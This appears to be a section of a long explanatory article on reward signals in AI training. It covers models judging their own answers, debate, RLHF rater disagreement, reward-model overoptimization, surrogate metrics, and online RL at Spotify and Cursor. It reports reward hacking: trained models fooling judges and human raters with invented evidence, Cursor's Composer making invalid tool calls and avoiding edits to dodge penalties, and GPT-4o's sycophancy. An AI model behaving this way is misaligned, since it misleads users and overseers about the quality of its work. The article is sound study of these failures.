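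Zhou also checked the answers against a key that neither the judge nor the training used. On 1,319 test problems, averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer in a short fixed format with extended reasoning switched off, so that there would be plenty of wrong answers for training to act on.

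The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy follows from the judge's error rates. Let a be the accuracy. The judge accepts a share 1 − FNR of the right answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR

Subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)FPR − a × FNR

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones. The gap between its acceptance rate and the true accuracy was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51, so more than two thirds of the final gap of 0.735 existed before any self-play. In one of the runs, training then raised the share of wrong answers the judge accepted to 90.6%, while the number of wrong answers barely changed.

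The gap reached 0.735, close to its limit of about 0.79. That is more informative than the limit itself, 1 − a, which Zhou emphasizes but which is true by definition because a pass rate can't exceed 1. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was 0.836 and the gap was only 0.086. A gap as large as 0.735 is therefore a risk for models working on problems they mostly get wrong.

A control experiment supports the view that the judge's rewards caused the increase. When Zhou rewarded answers that matched the key and kept the rest of the training the same, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points. However, with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose significantly in only three of five runs.

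Selecting among a model's outputs can have the same effect without any training. For each of 120 coding problems, Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs and choose the one it judged best. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Why a panel of judges accepted the same errors

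After training, even judges that had played no part in it accepted more of the wrong answers, so using a different judge may not solve the problem. The table shows one run. The panel accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
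| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Over three runs, the panel's average rose from 44% to 65%.

Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each judge accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their errors were independent, a panel that requires all three judges to agree would accept 0.5³ = 12.5%. Because the same answers tend to fool all three, the panel accepts 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%. If training makes 90% of the wrong answers look convincing, the panel accepts 65.6%.

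Overlap between the judges' errors explains less of the panel's failure in Zhou's run than in this example. The panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, and would have accepted about 47% if the judges' errors had been unrelated. The larger problem was that training against one judge also made the others more lenient or less accurate. Llama, for instance, also began to reject more right answers.

Training directly against the panel didn't help. The panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B's rate rose from 56% to 85%, though it was not on the panel.

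### Committing to an answer first

Zhou next told the Qwen3-4B judge to work out the problem itself and reject the candidate's answer when uncertain. On a sample of 128 test problems, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and accepted the candidate's answer only if the two matched. Although the judge could still see the candidate's answer, the share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, or about one in this sample.

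If the judge's answer is independent of the candidate's, a wrong answer can pass only when the judge happens to make the same mistake. The false positive rate therefore can't exceed the judge's own error rate:

FPR ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy)

The judge solved 93% of these problems, so the limit was 7%. A rate of 71.9% is far above that, which suggests that seeing the candidate's answer influenced the judge's calculation, or that the judge didn't really do one.

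Zhou attributes the improvement to committing first, but the rule for reaching a verdict also changed. The judge gave a score under the earlier instruction, while the new rule required an exact match. An experiment that changed only the order, or only the rule, would show how much each contributed.

The result also depended on the judge being much better at the task than the policy. Both were Qwen3-4B, but the judge solved 93% of the problems and the policy about 21%, presumably because the judge could reason before answering. If the judge had solved only as many problems as the policy, the limit on false positives would have been 79%, too high to offer much protection. The judge's ability also mattered in Zhou's coding experiment, where committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose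 own solutions were mostly wrong.

Zhou also used a stricter version, in which the judge is never shown the candidate's answer, as the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented false signs of progress, but accuracy stayed flat.

In effect, this method turns judging into a vote between two answers, so it has the same weakness to shared mistakes. One author developed it, using models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the main result comes from problems with short answers that a program can compare. A program can't compare essays this way, because two good ones won't match word for word. Model judges are also unreliable on such open-ended answers. In 150 comparisons where length, formatting or tone could mislead the judge, Yu and colleagues found that nine models without written criteria chose the better answer only 36% to 54%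 of the time on average.

### Debate before a judge who may be wrong

Debate is meant to help the judge by adding an opponent. Two copies of a model receive the same question and defend different answers. They take turns presenting arguments and criticizing each other's, and a judge who may know less than they do picks a winner. In training, the winner earns +1 and the loser −1, so debate is self-play in the same sense as chess, but the judge can pick the wrong winner.

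Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and nobody replies. Zhou describes the self-judging experiments as close to consultancy. Zhou also cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate worked better than consultancy when weak models judged stronger ones. Zhou did not train debaters, so the experiments don't show whether an opponent would have prevented the rise in false positives.

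A simple model shows when criticism should help. Suppose a critic talks the judge out of accepting a wrong answer with probability c, and out of accepting a right answer with probability w. The judge then accepts (1 − c)FPR of wrong answers and (1 − w)(1 − FNR) of right ones. J increases only if

c × FPR > w × (1 − FNR)

The table applies this to two judges. Zhou's judge, after self-play, accepted about 91% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. The other is a hypothetical strict judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones.

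| Judge | c | w | J without critic | J with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's judge | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Zhou's judge | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Strict judge | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

A critic that is three times as effective against wrong answers as against right ones greatly helps the lenient judge. The same critic makes the strict judge worse, because that judge accepts few wrong answers to begin with, and the critic persuades it to reject many right ones. A critic that is equally effective against right and wrong answers helps neither judge.

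Training debaters to win is likely to raise both c and w. It should raise c more if errors are easy to point out and check. When a critic objects that a solution gives 17 × 6 as 112, the judge only has to check one multiplication, and the same check would expose a false objection. If the dispute depends on knowledge the judge lacks, or on a long argument with no single faulty step, the judge may have to rely mostly on how convincing each side sounds. Training would then make both sides more persuasive without making the verdicts more accurate. When a question has one right answer, at least one debater has to defend a wrong answer, and training rewards that debater for winning.

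The two debaters may also overlook the same false assumption, just as KataGo's two copies shared a blind spot. Each debater would still win about half the time, so their win rates would reveal none of these problems. To detect them, researchers can hold back an answer key, as Zhou did, and compare the judge's accuracy before and after the debaters train.

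## What happens when human judges disagree?

No program can check many of the things people want from a language model, such as a clear explanation or a good poem. The usual substitute is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. Even when people disagree, the second model normally gives each answer a single score.

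### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this method to deep reinforcement learning, using simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts and learns from rewards that a neural network, the *reward model*, predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the policy's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
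3. The reward model trains on all the choices so far.

People took three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than 1% of the agent's behavior. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, it taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward.

The reward model assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

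P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The *Bradley-Terry model*, which uses the same idea as chess ratings, relates people's preferences between two answers to the difference in the answers' rewards. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the best fit is a gap of r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A policy that simply maximizes reward then gives answer A every time, because A has the higher reward, however small the gap.

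The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, with weight β, can reduce this effect. If that model gave A and B equally often, the best policy gives them in the ratio e^(0.41/β) to 1. It gives A 60% of the time at β = 1, which matches the vote, and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. How often the minority gets its preferred answer depends on a setting that developers may have chosen for other reasons. GRPO's normalization can make this worse by removing the size of the gap, as in the earlier film example.

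### Mistakes and differences of opinion

A 60–40 split in favor of A can arise in two ways. Everyone might agree on reflection that A is better but pick B by mistake 40% of the time. Or 60% of people might prefer A and 40% prefer B. If each person judges a pair only once, the data look the same in both cases.

Asking the same people again would help show whether a 60/40 split comes from random mistakes or settled opinions. People who choose at random with 60/40 odds would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while people with settled opinions would nearly always repeat it. Adding raters would help only with mistakes. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of 101 raters would pick it about 98% of the time.

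RLHF began by treating disagreement as random error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time, so they get even an obvious comparison wrong 5% of the time. In their robotics tasks, human comparisons were 50% to 100% as efficient as error-free simulated ones, except in one task where they worked better.

### Why annotators disagree

In a test reported in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators did so about 64% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why people disagree, using the individual ratings behind two datasets of chatbot answers, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five raters each).

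Raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded slight preferences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's original release left out the examples with high disagreement, so anyone who used it would have underestimated how often raters disagreed.

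A high share of split pairs doesn't by itself show that opinions differ. If four raters each make an independent mistake 10% of the time, they will split on 34% of pairs. The better evidence comes from reading the answers. Zhang and colleagues examined small samples by hand and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
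| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" |
| Taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | A simple or an advanced account of Schrödinger's cat |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Correcting the user's assumption or apologizing first |
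| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | A false claim that some raters may miss |

The researchers conclude that individual preferences explain most of the disagreement. The table supports this, although they inferred the causes from the text and agreed only moderately with each other about them (about 0.6 on a similar scale). Many of these disagreements are also fairly minor. Getting 356 words instead of 53 takes a reader an extra minute, but a disagreement over whether to answer a dangerous request could matter a great deal.

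Developers often replace the raters' choices with the majority's choice before training, which turns a 60–40 split into 100–0. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on averaged HelpSteer2 scores, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on a five-point scale when raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred each answer. Training standard models on every individual rating didn't solve the problem. The size of the predicted gap was slightly worse than chance at identifying the contested pairs.

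Language models used as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed and 73.8% of pairs where they disagreed. When one answer complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who deliberately chose a cautious policy would therefore get a lower score, even though many raters agreed with that policy.

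### What a vote leaves out

Suppose answer A makes 60% of users better off by 1 and 40% worse off by 5, compared with answer B. The average effect of choosing A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, but A still wins the vote, with a reward gap of +0.41. If the minority lost only 0.1, the average effect would be +0.56, but the votes would be the same.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but harms the poorer ones a lot. The paper proves that no method can always rank the options by their average benefit to users from comparisons alone, even with unlimited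 data.

They also prove that standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, provided the data compare every pair equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
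| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A. B may well be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But A would have won if C had not been in the data, so the result depends partly on which other answers the developers included.

This rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this incentive exists, but they don't show that raters act on it. A contractor paid by the hour probably has little reason to misreport, but an organized group of users might. Switching to another voting rule wouldn't remove the incentive entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule doesn't use chance and any of three or more options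 can win, then either voters can sometimes gain by misreporting or a single voter decides every outcome.

If disagreement is noise with the same distribution for every answer, standard training ranks answers by their average benefit. It can rank them incorrectly when some answers divide people much more than others.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative, *distributional preference learning*, estimates how widely people's scores for each answer vary. In one version, every answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

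P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60% vote fits a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, and equally well a difference of 2.5 with a spread of 10. The model can distinguish these only by using comparisons with other answers. A very divisive answer, for example, will win some comparisons against excellent answers and lose some against poor ones.

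To test the method, the researchers used a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models weren't told which standard applied to which pair. The researchers then counted how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Training data and method | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
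|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distributional, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the first percentile of the predicted range, so it penalizes answers that rate well by one standard and badly by the other. The distributional model's advantage depended on this score. When the researchers used its average score instead, it did worse than the standard model. They tested only how the models ranked answers and did not train a chatbot on these scores.

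Pessimism can also hurt the minority it might seem to protect. Suppose 80% of students lose 0.1 from reading about Pell Grants and 20% gain 5. The average is +0.92 and the standard deviation is about 2, so fitting a normal distribution puts the first percentile at −3.8. A pessimistic chatbot would leave out the grants because opinions about them vary, even though nobody loses more than 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on every rating, including ties and the strength of each preference. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, the new models would correctly identify the contested one about 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 44% to 49% for their standard models. Their main version also predicted preferences as accurately as the standard models. A developer who relied on these models to find contested questions would still miss many.

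### Other ways to combine preferences

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers several other rules. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which A gives +1 to 60% of users and −5 to the other 40%, and B gives everyone 0.

| Rule | What the model does | Average effect | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Always A | −1.4 | Ignores how much people gain or lose |
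| Maximize the average | Always B | 0 | Needs comparable measures of benefit, which people can exaggerate |
| Protect the worst-off group | Always B | 0 | A tiny loss to a few can block a large gain for everyone else |
| Match the vote | A 60% of the time | −0.84 | Gives many people the answer they don't want |
| Adapt to the user | A or B, by group | +0.6 | Requires knowing the user's group |

Adapting to the user works best here because different users can get different answers. It suits disagreements about length or format, and a chatbot can often just ask users which they prefer. It is less suitable for requests that could harm third parties, since other people's preferences also count.

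Another proposal is to train a policy that no rival policy could beat in a head-to-head vote. This is a form of self-play in which a model of people's preferences picks the winner. It helps when majority preferences form a cycle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If the three majorities are equally large, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. But if there are only two answers, it always gives the majority's choice, so it wouldn't help the 40% who lose 5.

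All these rules also require deciding whose preferences to count. If well-off students provide most of the comparisons, even a rule that weighs every comparison perfectly will mostly reflect what those students want.

### Raters with three minutes to decide

Raters can also agree and be wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more common, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 raters had three minutes to judge each response. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

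| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests.

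Later work casts doubt on how general this result is. In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code. They found that the code cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model was never given the stories. The model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

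Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer language model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the study with human raters.

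According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defend the missing information as realistic because a hurried rater can't check a long text either. That reasonably explains why raters lack the text, but not why the model answering the questions should lack it too. Although the measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, they are weak evidence about RLHF in general. A model is probably most likely to learn to persuade rather than answer accurately when it usually can't find the right answer and the judge can't check it. Both conditions also held in Zhou's experiments, where a model judged its own answers.

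### Too much optimization against a reward model

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it makes mistakes even when raters agree and are right. Training then favors answers that the reward model overrates, an effect called *overoptimization*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by replacing the human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimized policies against those models, and checked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

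The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

gold score = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have shifted, and α and β depend on the reward model. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight above.) For illustration, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3 give these scores:

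| KL divergence | 1 | 10 | 55 | 200 | 403 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0.90 | 1.75 | 2.22 | 1.49 | 0 |

A developer who sees only the learned reward would not notice the peak at 55. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from this optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. Penalizing KL divergence didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it had no clear advantage over stopping earlier.

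Removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons. Correcting for a bias toward long answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Fresh comparisons help more. Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on early behavior could fail badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on forever. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on new feedback slows overoptimization, although each round brings a smaller gain.

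Yan and colleagues tried a more cautious reward, a weighted mixture of the best single estimate and the lowest of several estimates. They report better and more stable results than standard RLHF on several benchmarks. But the estimates come from the same comparisons and share most of one network, so they may all overrate the same answers, much as Zhou's panel of judges accepted the same mistakes.

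Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move. In their model, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true rewards. Beyond K = log(1 + 2pM), more optimization can't raise the greatest possible gain. Going from 1,000 to 1 million relevant comparisons (pM) raises this threshold from 7.6 to 14.5, but raises the greatest possible gain by only 38%, from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

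This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It also held with random errors added to the comparisons.

Both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues use a single gold model, so every comparison has a right answer and any disagreement is noise. Real raters may want different things, in which case adding comparisons would make the reward model estimate the Borda ranking more accurately, but the students who need Pell Grants would still be outvoted.

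## Can an early signal stand in for a late outcome?

When the outcome that matters arrives too late to learn from, developers often train on something they can measure sooner. A rater can judge advice within minutes, for instance, but can't know by then whether it will work. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) gives the example of web advertising, where a click comes within seconds and a sale takes hours or days. Clicks give the learner much more feedback per day, but an ad that attracts clicks may sell very little.

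### When a surrogate is valid

An early measurement that replaces a later outcome is called a *surrogate*. For example, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, mention cholesterol as a surrogate for heart disease. The classic condition for a valid surrogate is that the action affects the outcome only through it:

P(outcome | surrogate, action) = P(outcome | surrogate)

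Once we know the surrogate's value, knowing which action produced it doesn't improve our prediction of the outcome.

Suppose 10% of people with high cholesterol develop heart disease, compared with 6% of people with low cholesterol. A drug raises the share of patients with low cholesterol from 20% to 70%. If it has no other effect, the overall risk falls from 9.2% to 7.2%. But if the drug also raises blood pressure, which adds 3 points to everyone's risk, the overall risk rises to 10.2%. The cholesterol readings are the same in both cases, so a learner rewarded for low cholesterol would prescribe the drug in both.

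A strong correlation in past data doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. People who return to a podcast the day after discovering it may be more likely to become regular listeners, but an app could raise next-day returns by sending reminders, without making anyone like the podcast more. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because the learner searches for any action that raises the surrogate, including actions nobody had tried when the data was gathered.

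### Shaping the reward without changing the best policy

Developers can also keep the late reward and add early hints to it, such as OpenAI Five's points for towers and gold. This is called *reward shaping*. Hints can backfire. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) reports that a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. If a cyclist earns 1 point for every meter it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away, a circle that takes it from 10 meters away to 8 and back earns 2 points every time.

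Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this problem:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and γ is the discount factor. The *potential* Φ is a number the designer assigns to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, the cyclist earns 2 points riding toward the goal and loses 2 riding away, so riding in circles earns nothing.

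To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the discounted bonuses from a starting state s₀:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last one disappears if the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks it towards zero, provided the potentials are bounded. The added rewards therefore sum to minus the potential of the starting state, s₀. If that potential is −10, a policy worth 3 becomes worth 13 and one worth 5 becomes worth 15, so their order doesn't change.

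Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environments, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such rewards, including OpenAI Five's points, may be harmless in a particular task, but they aren't guaranteed to be harmless in general.

The guarantee doesn't cover the speed of learning. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, because the best action in each state then has the highest expected immediate reward. But a designer who already knew that function would have little need for training. With a poor potential, the agent may spend a long time exploring in the wrong direction. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, although the size of the bonuses mattered less.

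Shaping also relies on the true reward arriving eventually. It helps when many actions come before the reward, but a music service can't use it to predict today whether listeners will still like a show in two months.

### Sales that may still happen

Advertisers care about *conversions*, which are purchases or other actions, chosen by the advertiser, that follow an ad. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, Chapelle (2014) notes that a conversion can come up to a month after the ad. If the learner waits a month for every result, its predictions become out of date. If it counts everyone who hasn't converted yet as a failure, it underestimates the conversion rate.

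*Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that only about 59% of conversions in a dataset from the advertising company Criteo came on the first day. If 10% of clicks eventually led to a sale, the first day's results would suggest a rate of 5.9%. The error would probably differ between products, since people take longer to decide on a sofa than on a phone case. A learner could therefore favor ads for phone cases because their sales come sooner.

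Chapelle's solution adds a second model, which predicts how long a conversion takes. Let p be the chance that a user eventually buys, and S(t) the share of eventual buyers who take longer than t days. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who hasn't bought by day t will still do so is

pS(t) / (1 − p + pS(t))

Suppose the probability of an eventual purchase, p, is 20% and delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of seven days. If there has been no purchase after one day, the chance of a later one is still 18%, but it falls to 8% after a week and 0.3% after a month. The learner should therefore almost ignore a missing purchase on the first day and treat it as a near-certain failure after a month.

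This works only if the delay model is accurate. In the Criteo data, the conversions after the first day were spread fairly evenly over a long period. If they were spread evenly over the next 29 days, about a third of all conversions would still be missing after a week. An exponential curve fitted to the first day would put that share at 0.2%, so the learner would treat many future buyers as non-buyers too early.

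### Forecasting two months of listening

Spotify had a similar problem when it wanted to recommend new podcasts that people would return to over 60 days, because a new show has no 60-day record. In an earlier paper also called *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) therefore forecast the 60-day result and updated the forecast every day.

The forecasts rely on older shows whose full results are known. A simplified version that uses only the first week is

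forecast = average 60-day result + C/(S + N/m) × (first-week result − average first-week result)

C measures how closely first-week and 60-day results vary together across the older shows, and S is how much first-week results vary between shows. N is how much results vary between listeners to the same show, and m is the number of listeners so far.

Suppose listeners to older shows returned on an average of 1 day in the first week and 3.4 days overall, with C = 0.12, S = 0.04 and N = 1. Listeners to a new show returned on an average of 1.3 days in its first week. The forecast for the overall total is 3.85 days if the new show has 25 listeners and 4.29 days if it has 2,500, because the good first week is less likely to be luck in the larger sample. The full model does this calculation for every day of the 60-day period.

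In McDonald and colleagues' data, eight days of listening explained half of the variation in long-term results between shows, and a month explained 95%, assuming a very large number of listeners. Their algorithm draws a random plausible value from each show's forecast and recommends the show with the highest draw, so shows with uncertain forecasts still get some recommendations.

The researchers compared this method with two others in a simulation with 200 real shows. One waited for full results, so it did poorly for the first 60 days. The other used only whether listeners returned the next day. It matched the forecasting method for about a month and then stopped improving, because it had settled on a few shows that had good next-day numbers but weren't the best in the long run.

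The model needed the data from older shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what it had learned from them with uninformative starting values, the model did about as badly as the method that waited for full results. An early signal could replace the 60-day wait here only because Spotify already had 60-day results for many other shows.

Spotify then tested the forecasts on hundreds of millions of users over two months. The control group's system gave new shows a default score and learned only from listeners whose 60 days were complete.

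| Change relative to the control group, per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| New shows tried by listeners | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

The results support the forecasts more than the full algorithm, because Spotify left deliberate exploration out of this test. The large gains for new shows are also relative to a system that had almost no information about them. But the test measured the 60-day outcome directly, so it could have revealed a forecast that favored the wrong shows. Across all shows, listeners tried slightly fewer new podcasts but listened longer, so a test that counted only first listens would have favored the worse system. Listening over 60 days is still a proxy for whether people are glad they listened.

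### Rewards from accepted code

Cursor, a code editor, gets feedback much faster. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. A simplified version of its reward is +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

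0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%.

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated model and collect the data for the next update. Compared with the previous model, the trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejected suggestions fell by about 30%.

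But accepted code isn't always useful. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that Copilot's developers originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. They added other targets, including how many accepted characters stay in the code, and report a 20% increase in that measure.

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours, including tests of each new version before release. In a comparison run with real users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it's hard to tell how reliable these small changes are.

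Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards:

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor changed the reward.

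Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because users notice when their work isn't getting done. This is plausible when a program won't run, but less so when code has a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

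### GPT-4o and thumbs-up ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favor agreeable answers.

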